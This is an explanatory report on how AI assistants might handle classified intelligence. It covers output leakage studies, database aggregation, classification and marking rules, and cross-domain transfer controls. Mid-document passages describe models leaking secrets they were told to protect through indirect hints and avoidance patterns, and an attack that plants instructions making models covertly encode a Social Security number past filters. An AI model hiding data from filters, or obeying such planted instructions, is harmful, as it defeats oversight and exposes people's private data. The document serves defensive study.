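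A reply can expose a source even if it reveals nothing about the battery's movements. Suppose a reply locates a launcher in a wood to within two metres. If no public sensor could find a launcher under those trees, C learns that A has a secret sensor or somebody nearby, and roughly how precise that source is. Refusals can also give information away. *NCSC Technical Report*, a 1996 survey by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues for the US National Computer Security Center, lists the presence or absence of data among the clues a database user can reason from. If the assistant answers B's questions about Monday and Wednesday but declines one about Tuesday, B learns that Tuesday matters.

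Replies also show what A's system can and cannot do. If reports on the site stop whenever the sky is cloudy, C can infer that A relies on satellite cameras there, and an enemy who obtained the reports would know when to move the next battery. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argued in *Mind the Gap* that attackers can extract a military model's training data and copy its behaviour just by observing its outputs, which would undermine restrictions on sharing weights. They did not test a military model, but A still has to treat a long run of replies as evidence about the system that wrote them.

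### Secret words in stories

Hints are the hardest of these to measure, because people can disagree about whether one is there. To score them, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave a model one of 15 secret words, such as "violin" or "patience", and told it not to mention the word or hint at it in any way. They then asked it for a short story, typically of about 450 words. In a separate session, the same model read two stories with different secrets and had to pick the one that went with a given word. Guessing would be right half the time. The researchers showed each pair in both orders, because some models tend to choose the first story.

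None of the stories contained its secret word, but when the word was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. In a harder test, the reader saw one story and had up to 20 guesses at the exact word.

| Model | Right story picked, writer told not to reveal the word | Right story picked, writer told to avoid anything linked to it | Exact word guessed, out of 30 trials |
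|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% | 14 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 8 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% | 1 |

The stronger instruction pushed most scores far below 50% because the models wrote so far away from the secret that the reader picked the other story. When Opus had to hide "patience", it wrote about a man smashing a plate and driving at over ninety. A reader who knows about this pattern can reverse their guess. GPT-5.4 looked like the safest model under the first instruction, but under the second, a reversed guess would be right 91% of the time.

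Holtzman and West conclude that today's leading models cannot be neutral about a secret. Their figures support a slightly weaker claim, since DeepSeek's 47.5% is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The stronger instruction also cut the number of exact words guessed from 45 in 210 trials to 2. It helped against a reader with no idea what the secret was, but often failed against one with a shortlist, such as an adversary trying to work out whether A knows about Tuesday.

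Two other results matter for A. The Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters leaked nothing measurable, but the 70-billion one scored 84%. Every model in the main comparison scored higher when the secret was in the user's message instead of the standing instructions, with DeepSeek reaching 94%. Retrieval systems often put documents in the user's message too.

The results for short stories may not apply to intelligence reports. When the researchers asked for five-paragraph essays, only Llama leaked, at 71%, and the other models scored between 45% and 53%. An essay's fixed structure probably leaves fewer choices for the secret to influence. The secrets were also single words in very short prompts, and Holtzman and West suggest that a longer context might drown out their influence. The researchers tested only models as readers, not people.

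### Numbers that models avoid

The other study looked at secrets with an exact value. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, gave eight commercial models a random number of one to eight digits and told them never to reveal it. All eight refused every direct request. The researchers then sent harmless requests, such as for a recipe or a list of random numbers, and trained a small separate model to work out the secret from the replies. They trained it on replies from the same commercial model when it had been given secrets they had chosen.

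With two-digit secrets, this recovered the whole number every time from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four digits, it succeeded 82% of the time for Opus and 44% for Gemini, where a blind guess would succeed once in 10,000. With eight digits, it recovered at most 41% of individual digits, against 10% by chance. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast leaked nothing measurable at four digits or more. These figures are the best results over many combinations of request and method, so a typical attempt would do worse.

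The likely cause is avoidance, as with the stories. A model told to keep the number 47 secret tends to leave it out when asked for random numbers, and over many replies its absence becomes noticeable. Across the eight models, those that avoided their secret more also tended to leak more. When the context held several other numbers that the models had not been told to protect, those numbers stayed at chance level.

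An assistant can leak more of a secret under a long, formal policy, the kind a security office would naturally write, than under a short request. The attack got 64% of Opus's digits right when the instructions were a long policy that called the number "classified information" and listed the model's obligations. It got 5%, which is below chance, when they were a one-line request to keep the number private. GPT-5.4 showed the same pattern, while Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked about two-thirds of its digits whatever the wording.

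Deleting the numbers from a model's replies does not stop the replies from revealing a secret number. Fairoze and colleagues tested this with 178 real users' requests and a one-digit secret. After removing every digit from the replies, they could still identify Opus's secret from the remaining words 61% of the time, against 10% by chance.

They also tested whether a given record had been in the context, which is close to asking whether A has an intercept. They gave Opus a random selection of one invented user's personal memories and had it write routine messages. From one email about the user's productivity at work, their trained classifier correctly detected a memory about books on adoption, which the email never mentioned. An ordinary AI judge, which looked for memories in the text itself, found 8% of those present and wrongly flagged 2.4% of those absent. At the same false-alarm rate,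 the trained classifier found 14%. Even with this low detection rate, a positive result would raise a suspicious adversary's estimate that A has the intercept from 30% to about 71%, if the same rates applied. They may not apply, because the test used only one user profile.

An attacker who can also plant instructions does much better. Fairoze and colleagues got two models acting as personal assistants to encode a nine-digit Social Security number in a harmless-looking feature of their replies. They recovered the first digit in 97% of trials with Opus and 89% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. In those cases, they recovered the other eight digits 76% of the time with Opus and 47% with Gemini. Opus also wrote the number out openly in 69 of 70 trials, so a filter could have caught it, but Gemini never wrote it openly.

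The attack on harmless replies requires the attacker to know which model wrote them and how long the secret is, and the model's instructions must single out that secret for protection. Nobody has shown that the attack works on a free-text secret such as "the battery left on Tuesday". Other material in the context can weaken the leak. When the researchers placed a two-digit secret in a cluttered memory file, the rate of full recovery fell from 38% to 3% for Opus, though it stayed above 50% for Gemini.

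Together, the two studies lend some support to the strict labelling rule, under which the assistant's draft about the empty site became Top Secret/X only because the intercept was in the context. A secret can shape text that never mentions it, and there is much more room for this in a ten-page assessment than in a single plain sentence.

### How repetition adds up

A weak hint becomes a strong one if the reader sees enough of them. Suppose that the battery left on either Tuesday or Thursday, with equal probability, and that anyone who reads one of A's replies can pick the right day 79% of the time. This borrows the top score from the story experiment and simplifies it, because that reader had two stories to compare. Before reading anything, the reader is missing one bit of information. One reply supplies about a quarter of it:

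**1 + 0.79 log₂ 0.79 + 0.21 log₂ 0.21 ≈ 0.26 bits**

Now let the reader collect 11 replies, guess from each one separately and go with the majority. The majority is right whenever at least six of the guesses are:

**Σₖ₌₆¹¹ C(11, k) × 0.79ᵏ × 0.21¹¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 98.5%**

Three replies would already give 89%, and five would give 93%.

This assumes that the replies are independent, so that one misleading reply does not make the next more likely to mislead. That is doubtful when the same model writes them all from the same documents. In the story experiment, GPT-5.4 always matched "entropy" to the right story and never matched "bracket" to the right one. If a reader were always right about 79% of secrets and always wrong about the rest, the average score would still be 79%, but reading 11 replies would be no more accurate than reading one. Real replies probably fall between full independence and this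 extreme, and answers to varied questions over several months should be closer to independent than answers to one question asked 11 times.

There is some direct evidence that leaks accumulate. *It Takes Two* (2026) measured the share of a user's personal details that a small model had revealed inappropriately at least once. This share rose with each task and reached about 26% after 48 tasks, while special training kept it below 5%. The test used the CIMemories benchmark. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that many labels are missing from the benchmark's public release, which makes results hard to reproduce.

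Several replies read together can also reveal something that none of them contains. When Holtzman and West told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to avoid anything linked to its secret word, it set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, even though the secret word varied. When the word was "lighthouse", it set the story in a hospital waiting room. A reader could not have guessed the word from that story alone, but could work it out by elimination after reading the other 14.

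### Inference and aggregation in older databases

Database researchers studied this problem long before language models existed. *Secure Databases* (1979) describes it using two sets, the facts a user knows and the facts the user is not allowed to know. Each query adds to the first set, and security fails as soon as the two sets overlap.

Ashby and colleagues separate two versions of the problem, inference and aggregation. Inference means deducing a more sensitive fact from less sensitive ones. Su and Ozsoyoglu (1991), in *Controlling FD and MVD Inferences in Multilevel Relational Database Systems*, give the example of a table of warships and their weapons in which some rows are too secret for a particular user to see. If the user knows that every warship carries the same weapons, they can deduce the hidden rows from the visible ones. The standard example of aggregation is an intelligence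 agency's telephone book, which is classified as a whole although each entry is unclassified.

Some aggregation problems have a good solution. If an employee's name and a salary figure are sensitive only together, a designer can store them in two tables and restrict access to a third table that links them. The telephone book is harder because all its entries are alike, and no single link needs protecting. Ashby and colleagues found no general solution for such cases. In another of their examples, a report that one circuit in a communications network has failed is harmless, but a list of all the failures may show that the network now depends on a single line. Similarly, C learns very little from one reply of "no information available", but a year of such replies reveals A's blind spots.

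Limits on how much each query returns fail because the user can ask again. A system may refuse to show more than 20 telephone numbers at once, but unless it records what each user has seen, 50 queries will produce 1,000 numbers. Limits on each person's total access are stronger, but users can still combine what they retrieve. Ashby and colleagues describe 1,000 items in ten blocks of 100, where any collection of more than 300 is sensitive. If each user may open three blocks, nobody can exceed the limit alone, but two users with no blocks in common have 600 items between them. Users may also need an item in a block that they cannot open.

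Reviewing items one at a time does not catch sensitive combinations, because each item is harmless on its own and a careful reviewer correctly passes it. Audit logs can reveal someone who is collecting too much, but usually only afterwards, and a patient user can stay under the threshold for detection. Protecting every item at the level of the most sensitive combination works, but it denies most people the harmless items they need.

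Separate agencies have the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Double Blind Comparisons* (2011) describes the joint security teams that American agencies form for major public events. Each agency may have a file on the same person, but security and privacy rules prevent the agencies from simply joining their databases.

### Models that join scattered facts

Researchers have begun to measure how often language models connect facts without being asked. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, wrote 288 synthetic histories in which several conversations revealed something sensitive about a person only when combined. For example, a user might mention an appointment date in one conversation and a booking code in another, and a later directory entry might show that the code stands for counselling at a particular clinic. The researchers then asked an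 assistant for something ordinary that did not require the connection, such as a packing list, and told it not to volunteer private facts.

A 9-billion-parameter model stated the whole connection in 22.9% of cases when it had the full history in its context, and in between 5.9% and 13.9% of cases when one of six memory systems selected what it could see. Nobody was attacking the system or asking about the secret. All the models in the study were fairly small, with at most 31 billion parameters, and AI judges graded the answers.

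Disclosure depended most on whether the records visibly concerned the same person. The researchers replaced shared names and reference codes with a different label in each place, but left the clinic, the service and the date readable. In cases where all three remained visible, disclosures fell from 15.0% to 1.9% with one memory system and from 16.4% to 7.7% with another. At A, a unit's name or a case number could connect separate reports in the same way.

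Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested a deliberate attack in a setting much like that of several agencies answering questions separately. Each defending model held one harmless table, such as customer numbers and names, or customer numbers and purchases. An attacking model questioned them in turn and combined the answers, following a correct plan supplied by the researchers. The test covered 119 scenarios, some with a sensitive conclusion and some with a harmless one.

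| Defence | Sensitive requests blocked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Each model reasons before answering | 31–39% | 64–76% |
| Each model also considers what the questioner may be trying to learn | 89–97% | 53–62% |
| The models pool their query histories, and any one can block an answer | 86–90% | 66–70% |

The blocking range in the first row covers Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other figures also include GPT-5. Suspicion alone worked against attacks, but it also stopped many legitimate questions. Pooling the histories blocked nearly as many attacks and was more useful, presumably because the models could judge by what the attacker had actually collected.

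Giving a group of assistants a shared memory can also move privacy violations from their messages into the memory, where someone who checks only the messages would miss them. In one system that *PiSAs* (2026) tested under strict privacy instructions, adding private and shared memory cut inappropriate disclosures in messages between agents from 9.9% to 6.4%. But across the whole system, violations of the rules on who could see information rose from 15–28% to 36–50%, depending on the level of instruction, because the information was now in the memory.

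### What the defences achieve

The most dependable defence is to keep the secret out of the context, so that it cannot influence the reply. This is the same idea as noninterference, and it needs no judgement about which phrases are suggestive. It also reduces usefulness the most. When Yang and colleagues let the model see only the first record the search found, complete disclosures fell to zero with both memory systems they tested, but task completion fell from 20% to 13% with one and from 18% to 16% with the other. A would lose more than that if the intercept were its only good evidence. Removing the intercept also doesn't protect secrets in the model's weights or stop B from combining harmless reports itself.

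Telling the model to be discreet is easier but much less reliable. In the same study, a stronger privacy instruction cut disclosures from 11.1% to 5.9% with one memory system, but only from 13.9% to 13.2% with the other. A second model that checked each answer against a list of what the task allowed cut disclosures to 0.3% or less. This filter could catch connections stated in the text, but it would miss the hidden patterns that Fairoze and colleagues found.

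Fixed-format answers limit how many choices the model can make. In the story experiment, short jokes leaked nothing, with scores between 46% and 55%, partly because some models tend to repeat the same joke. Opus told one about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets. A short format is not enough by itself. In Fairoze and colleagues' main tests, lists of random numbers leaked far more than free prose did. Both results fit the idea that a secret leaks most where the model has many free choices of the same kind as the secret. For A, a suitable form might ask only whether the site is occupied (yes, no or unknown) and how confident the assistant is (low, medium or high). The nine possible answers carry at most 3.2 bits. The intercept could still affect which box the assistant ticks, and a free-text box for remarks would undo much of the benefit.

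Coarser values hide the quality of a source especially well. Giving a launcher's position to the nearest kilometre instead of the nearest metre removes about 20 bits of information, because a square region 100 kilometres across contains 10 billion one-metre squares but only 10,000 one-kilometre squares. C can then no longer tell how precise A's sensor is, though it can still tell that A found a launcher under trees. Separate reports can also undo the blurring when combined. If A reports that the battery left between Sunday and Tuesday, and another agency with the same intercept reports that it left between Tuesday and Thursday, a reader of both knows that it left on Tuesday. Yang and colleagues tested a stricter version, consistently masking or generalising personal details before they reached the model. This stopped every complete disclosure, but task completion fell from about 20% to 5%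 with one memory system and from 18% to 7% with the other.

Some secure databases give less-cleared users a false record, known as a cover story. *Inference and Cover Stories* warns that one wrong detail may make a user doubt the rest and look for the truth by other means. Holtzman and West tried something similar by telling models to focus on a decoy word. With Llama, readers could identify the real secret only 51% of the time, and the decoy 71% of the time. But the decoy had little effect on Sonnet. An intelligence assistant that skewed its assessments towards a decoy would also mislead the people it is meant to inform.

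A limit on total disclosure is the only one of these defences aimed directly at aggregation. Ashby and colleagues describe a 1994 scheme by Amihai Motro, Donald Marks and Sushil Jajodia that records which database rows each user has seen and refuses any query that would take the user past a threshold. Equivalent questions count towards the same limit, such as questions about Division A and Building 1 if everyone in the division works in that building. But the scheme handled only single tables and simple queries, and measuring what a paragraph implies is much harder than counting rows. A could instead set a limit in bits. At 0.26 bits a reply, a limit of half a bit would allow only one reply. But nobody has measured how many bits a real intelligence report gives away, so A would have no sound way to count replies towards the limit.

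The count would also have to cover everyone who might share what they learn, including readers in other agencies. Pooling histories, as in Patil and colleagues' experiment, could be one way to do this, but A would have to show other agencies what its users have been asking. Those questions can reveal an operation, as B's questions about the beach did, and the shared record would become another collection more sensitive than any single item in it.

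## Deciding how an output is marked and who may receive it

No defence can guarantee that a reply is free of hints, so agency A must still decide how to mark each output and who may read it. The American rules for that decision are in *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which the Information Security Oversight Office at the National Archives oversees. The order is evidently still in force. In August 2026, the Air Force listed it among the rules that a planned AI marking system would have to manage, according to IC News' *Air Force posts ACME RFI*.

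### Original and derivative classification

*Original classification* is the initial decision that a piece of information needs protection. Only the president, the vice-president, agency heads and specially authorised officials may make it, and they must be able to describe the damage that disclosure would cause.

People without the authority to make original classification decisions use *derivative classification*, in which new material carries its sources' markings. An analyst who uses several sources lists them and applies the latest declassification date among them. In 2017, the last year with a government-wide count, agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*.

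*Classification guides* turn original decisions into rules that staff can apply. A guide for A's subject might contain these invented entries:

| Information | Marking |
|---|---|
| A foreign missile battery has left its site | Secret, releasable to C |
| The time it left, if known only from an intercept | Top Secret/X, no foreign release |
| A listens to a particular officer's telephone | Top Secret/X, no foreign release |

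The marking of a departure time depends on how A learned it, so nobody can mark "Tuesday night" correctly from the words alone.

*Portion markings* give each paragraph and title its own label, and the whole document takes the highest of these labels. A reader can then quote an unclassified paragraph from a Top Secret report without asking anyone. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Classification Management and Control Markings System* (2013) requires portion markings in intelligence documents. It also tells staff to use the lowest appropriate classification and the least restrictive release limits. Public documents do not show whether this directive is unchanged in 2026.

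### A sentence with no known source

Derivative classification depends on writers knowing which sources they have used. When A's assistant writes "The battery left on Tuesday night", the time may come from the intercept in its context or from a report it was fine-tuned on. The model may also have inferred it from a newspaper's account of Tuesday's road closures and the satellite report of an empty site on Wednesday. The sentence would be Top Secret/X if the time came from the intercept, but might be only Secret if the model inferred it.

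A can tell from its logs which documents the assistant retrieved, but not which of them shaped the sentence. If A asks the assistant for its sources, the citations are also generated text and may include a document that supports the sentence but had no part in producing it. A could run the question again without the intercept and see whether the answer changes. That is a reasonable test for one document, but ten documents have 1,024 possible combinations. If two documents both give the time, removing only one of them will not change the answer. A also cannot use this test to remove a report from the weights. A truthful source list for the fine-tuned model might have to name all 100,000 reports in its training data.

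The order also requires every derivative marking to identify the person who applied it. Software can therefore propose a marking, but a named person must take responsibility for it, and that person could not properly check 10,000 replies a day.

Under the order, a compilation of individually unclassified items may be classified if it reveals an association or relationship that no single item reveals and that meets the standards for classification. The assistant could produce such a compilation in one reply. If no guide covers it, there is no marking to carry forward, and the order's procedure is to protect the material and send it to an agency with classification authority, which has 30 days to decide. Officials sometimes restrict such material without classifying it. In July 2026, the Pentagon removed 25 years of unclassified weapons-test reports from its public website because adversaries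 could use AI to combine them, as reported in The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). Anyone with a military access card can still read them.

In cases of significant doubt, the order requires officials to leave information unclassified or use the lower level. But those provisions concern doubt about how much damage disclosure would cause. The order does not make clear how to mark the assistant's sentence when an officer knows that the intercept is Top Secret and is unsure only whether the model used it.

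### Marking by input or by content

A could give every output the combined label of everything in the model's context. An ordinary program can do this without judging the text, and the label also covers outputs that carry hidden hints, which researchers have found in stories and random numbers. The joint guidance on AI data security generally recommends giving outputs the same classification as inputs. Britain's 2018 classification policy similarly required files and email chains to carry the highest marking of anything in them.

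The drawback is label creep, which kept the sentence "The site was empty on Wednesday" from both B and C. Marking everything this way also conflicts with the American instructions to prepare documents, where practicable, for release at the lowest possible level.

Marking by content would make that sentence Secret, as a sensible officer would, but it requires a person or system that can understand the text. J.D. Smith, who ran the Pentagon's records and declassification division, gave the example of "kiloton", which is harmless in an agriculture department document about grain but may be secret in one about nuclear weapons. Smith said models could now learn such distinctions, according to Federal News Network's *DoD study sees ‘big breakthrough’ with using AI for declassification* (2024). Even a perfect understanding of the text, however, would not reveal where "Tuesday night" came from.

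Portion markings allow a compromise in which the assistant writes each paragraph in a separate run, with documents of only one label in the context. Each paragraph would then take the label of its own inputs, and one intercept would no longer raise the marking of the whole report. This works only if the model has not trained on X. It also prevents the assistant from connecting documents with different labels, except in a final paragraph that carries the combined label. For many reports that limitation is probably acceptable, because readers at B would at least receive the other paragraphs.

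### When the originator must agree

Recipients may need permission to share even a correctly marked output. Some American intelligence is marked ORCON ("originator controlled"), which means recipients need the originating agency's permission to pass it beyond their own organisation and a few related offices. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Application of Dissemination Controls* reserves ORCON for a short list of cases, such as intelligence that would expose a source to effective countermeasures. Agencies may not use it where other markings would give enough protection. Australia similarly requires agencies to get the originator's approval before changing a classification.

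Suppose the satellite report came from another agency, which marked it ORCON and sent it to A but not B. Any analysis that incorporates the report "in whole or in part" may go only to the report's authorised recipients, unless the originator approves others. The originator should normally review a request within three days and decide within seven, or within 24 hours if the matter is urgent. It must justify a refusal in writing.

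Those times suit a finished report better than a conversation. If 1% of B's 10,000 daily questions drew on ORCON material, originators would receive 100 requests a day, and the analysts would have moved on before most of the answers arrived. The guidance encourages originators to approve further recipients in advance and to record the approval in a form that people and machines can read. Advance approval is close to essential for an assistant, because software could check it before retrieving the document.

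These rules are harder to apply to training. If fine-tuning on an ORCON report counts as incorporating it, every answer from the model may need the originator's consent. The guidance was written for analytic reports and does not mention model weights. An agency can avoid the question by keeping ORCON material out of training and in the document store, where the originator's limits can still apply to each document.

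### Writing for a wider audience

Intelligence agencies often write two versions of a report. The fuller version describes the source. The other, which more people may read, appears below a line on the page called a *tearline*. Under the 2013 directive, originators are to use tearlines or similar techniques to separate the substance of restricted intelligence from details of sources and methods.

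A could ask its assistant to produce the lower version by removing the secrets from the full report. This is convenient, but the intercept is still in the context while the model writes, so A is again relying on the model to leave it out. It would be safer to start a new session with an unmodified commercial model and give it only documents that C may read, because the model would then have no information about Tuesday's call to reveal.

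If A sends C a report only when an intercept prompts A to look at a site, C could still infer something about the intercepts from the timing of the reports. A can reduce this leak by reporting on a fixed schedule.

Sometimes the secret itself has to go to more people. If C's ships are about to pass the battery's new position, a report that mentions only the empty site is not much use. Somebody with authority over the intercept must then decide how much to release and how to disguise its source. A model is poorly suited to doing this alone, because it requires judging what C already knows and what an enemy reading C's messages could work out.

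### How accurately models assign markings

There is little public evidence on automatic marking. *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification* (Gelbard and Hamilton, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, 2025) describes models trained to predict the classification of American government documents that have since been declassified. The best, a language model called DeBERTa, found just over 70% of the Top Secret documents. Its *macro F1* score, which balances missed documents against false alarms and gives each classification level equal weight, was 0.75 out of 1. Older machine-learning methods had similar overall accuracy but missed more of the Top Secret documents, which were a small minority.

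Missing almost 30% of Top Secret documents would be unacceptable in a system that released text by itself. The figure is probably a poor guide to what a leading model could do in late 2026, since DeBERTa is a small model from 2020 and the training set was limited. The documents came from scans with many misread characters, and some still contained traces of their original markings, which a model could exploit. Gelbard and Hamilton also warn that the human labels are uncertain. The Knight First Amendment Institute notes that the State Department may approve a document for release and the CIA may then insist that it stay secret. When the agencies disagree, a model that matched one agency's decision would be wrong by the other's standard.

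The study also predicted a level for a whole document from its text. Derivative classification also requires the model to consult sources and guides, and to mark portions, compartments and release limits. Gelbard and Hamilton suggest supplying classification guidance through retrieval, which would make the test more realistic.

Models have scored higher on an easier task. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (Dobrovolskyi, 2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to sort documents into seven categories, such as medical, financial and confidential. It correctly classified 95.0% of 1,000 synthetic documents, compared with 75.4% to 79.9% for commercial models that received only a standard prompt. It scored 93.8% on 500 documents from public datasets, but none of those belonged to the confidential category, because real classified documents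 are not public. The model does not distinguish Secret from Top Secret. The most relevant finding for A is that a model small enough to run on one computer can learn a fixed set of categories, so A would not need to send its documents to a commercial service for marking.

### The Air Force system and the Pentagon pilot

The Pentagon has wanted to automate this work for years. Defense One's *The Pentagon Wants to Automate Some Classification Decisions* (2018) described its search for software to help set a document's classification level, remove passages a given reader may not see, and block improper sharing.

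The current attempt is the Air Force's Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools. On 5 October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small-scale trial across the department. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* reports that the Air Force secretary will run it and the under secretary for intelligence and security will oversee it. The first deployment is due within 180 days, by early April 2027. Feinberg wrote that outdated procedures produce wrong classifications and prevent parts of the department from using data held by others.

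The volume of work is a strong argument for some automation. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reports a backlog of roughly 140 million paper pages. At one page a minute, reading them once would take about 1,400 years of full-time work. Scanning them would introduce misread characters, which were also a problem in the Lincoln Laboratory study.

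If the pilot succeeds, ACME will become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for all of the department's original classification decisions. This could mean that ACME would record the decisions officials have made, replacing guides that are out of date or contradict each other, which would be useful and fairly safe. It could also mean that ACME would make the decisions itself, which is closer to Lawrence's description. The executive order seems to rule that out, since it gives that power only to officials identified by name or position.

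It is also unclear how finished ACME is. Feinberg's memo describes tools the Air Force has already created, but in late August the Air Force was still asking companies whether they could build such a system and gave them a week to reply. The Pentagon did not immediately say which AI models the pilot would use. In late November, Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reported that the rollout was under way. No accuracy figures appear to be public.

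Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, told Lawrence that automation could correct markings that are too high or too low and speed up sharing within coalitions. He thinks most of the information is not sensitive enough for a wrong marking to matter much. But he warned that a system could make mistakes faster than people, that allies with weak security might lose what they receive, and that adversaries could piece together a growing supply of declassified facts. He questioned whether the pilot was long enough.

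### Counting the errors

At the 2017 rate of 49 million derivative decisions a year, a system that was wrong 1% of the time would make 490,000 mistakes a year, or more than 1,300 a day. Nobody has published a reliable error rate for people, so it is unknown whether that would be an improvement. The pilot could measure this rate by giving officers and ACME the same documents.

The two kinds of mistake also do different harm. Suppose A's assistant answers 2.5 million questions a year from B, and A lets it search everything and marks the replies afterwards. The context contains X material in 750,000 cases, and the reply reveals some of it in 75,000 of those. A content checker finds 70% of the revealing replies, roughly the Lincoln Laboratory figure, and wrongly flags an assumed 5% of the others.

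| Method | Replies marked too low | Replies marked too high |
|---|---|---|
| Highest input label | 0 | 675,000 |
| Content checker that finds 70% | 22,500 | 33,750 |
| Content checker that finds 99% | 750 | 33,750 |

Let *R* be the number of times worse it is to mark a reply too low than too high. The 70% checker does less total harm than the highest-label rule only if

**22,500R + 33,750 < 675,000, or R < 28.5**

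With the 99% checker, the limit rises to 855, so the choice depends heavily on how well the checker works. It also depends heavily on how A values a lost source against a delayed warning. The figure of 28.5 looks far too low if a leaked intercept leads an officer to change telephones and A loses years of access, but it may be about right if most leaks are trivial, as Wallin suggests.

An average can mislead because a few mistakes on either side may cause most of the damage. A could use the highest-label rule for its most fragile sources and a checker for the rest. It could also have an officer approve every reply the checker clears for release. The 70% checker would clear 663,750 replies a year, of which about one in 30 would be wrong. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take about 13 full-time officers. With the 99% checker, only about one in 850 would be wrong, and officers may stop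 looking for mistakes if they almost never find any.

### What "machine-generated" tells a reader

A recipient may also want to know whether a person or a machine produced a report. In 2025, the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images and maps, began labelling some of its products "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’: NGA circulates AI-generated intel, director says* reports that the agency's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said no human hands had touched these products, and that commanders and the president needed to know this so they could ask further questions.

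Software fills in the label for each product to show whether a machine interpreted the image, distributed the product, or both. The agency has not released the label's full text, and what it has described publicly does not include which model was used, how often that model is wrong, or how confident it was in this case. Without those details, a commander who reads that a machine identified a launcher knows to be careful but can't judge how much to trust the identification.

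The label also has no bearing on secrecy. A machine-generated report still needs a classification and release limits, and the executive order requires someone to be identified as having applied them. NGA has not explained publicly how it meets that requirement for a product made without human involvement. If A adopted a similar label, it would be useful to add whether the model had trained on classified reports and which documents were in its context. A would often have to keep the list of documents to itself, because the titles alone could expose a source.

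### Labels that software can check

People can easily read a marking typed at the top of a page, but software needs the same information in a fixed format. The 2013 directive requires American intelligence systems to follow technical standards for machine-readable markings and to reject material without proper markings, unless they have a waiver.

NATO has two standards for marking data. STANAG 4774 defines the format of a confidentiality label, with separate fields for the policy it follows, the classification, and categories such as compartments or release lists. The policy field matters because "Secret" means slightly different things in different countries. A file can also carry an alternative label that gives the marking under a partner's policy.

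STANAG 4778 covers *binding*, which ties a label to particular data. The label can be inside the file, in a wrapper around it, or in a separate record that points to it. With cryptographic binding, the sender's software computes a hash of the data and signs it together with the label. If someone changes "Top Secret" to "Secret", or pastes a paragraph into the file, the signature no longer matches and the receiving system can refuse the file. Binding without a signature gives much less protection, since anyone who can edit the file can edit the label.

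For A, this would let a transfer system compare a report's release list with the intended recipient without interpreting the prose. But the signature only proves who applied the label and that nothing has changed since. If the assistant's reply reveals the intercept and A's software labels the reply Secret, releasable to C, the signature will still be valid and the transfer system will let the reply through to C. The binding is also lost when a reader at B retypes a sentence into a new document or gives the report to another model to summarise. B's software then has to attach a new label, and it can carry over A's restrictions only if it kept a record of where the text came from.

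## Moving outputs between networks and agencies

Software can read a signed label to determine where a report may go, but A still needs a way to move the report off its Top Secret network without opening a route for anything else. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for gateways* (2025) requires a cross-domain solution for any link between a Secret or Top Secret network and another security domain.

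Suppose agency B asks about the missile battery again. Agency A starts a new session with an unmodified commercial model and gives it only the satellite report. The session produces a one-page report that the site was empty on Wednesday, with a satellite picture attached. The report is labelled Secret, releasable to ally C.

### From A to B

A's analyst first requests the report's release. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Data transfers* (2026) requires a "trustworthy source" to review, authorise and digitally sign anything leaving a Secret or Top Secret network. The chief information security officer must approve the source, which can be a person or a service. New Zealand's signals-intelligence agency, the GCSB (2025), describes trusted sources as designated personnel, which seems to rule out software.

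The report then goes to a *guard*, a program or appliance that decides whether a file may cross. The guard blocks everything by default. It checks that the signature is valid and that the label permits the file on a Secret network.

Next, the guard converts the file. A Word document can contain deleted sentences, comments and small programs that don't appear on the page, and converting it to plain text removes most hiding places. Conversion also changes the file's hash, so A's signature no longer matches. The guard therefore has to check A's signature before converting the file, then add its own signature to the converted version.

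Content filters check a file's type, structure, metadata and markings, and search for listed words such as the name of compartment X. The Australian rules require blocking files that the filters cannot inspect and holding suspicious ones for a person to review. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019), people are unreliable at finding hidden content without technical help, and get worse as the material becomes longer or arrives more often.

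The report finally crosses through a *data diode*, hardware that passes data in only one direction. In a common design, one end of an optical fibre has a light source and the other has only a sensor. An attacker on B's network cannot send a command up that line, whatever software they have broken into. But a diode that points from A to B does not stop secrets from leaving A, because it would carry a stolen archive as readily as one page. B also cannot use it to confirm receipt. The Australian rules therefore require separate upward and downward paths, each with its own checks, and B sends its questions and receipts along the upward one.

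If the guard rejects the report, B should not find out why. A notice that the report contained X material would itself disclose information, so the Australian Signals Directorate advises that failed transfers should give low-side users no new information.

Transfer logs record who authorised each transfer, what moved, when, why, how, and between which systems. The Australian Signals Directorate requires these logs to be fully checked at least monthly for Secret and Top Secret systems, so a mistaken release could go unnoticed for weeks.

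### From B to C

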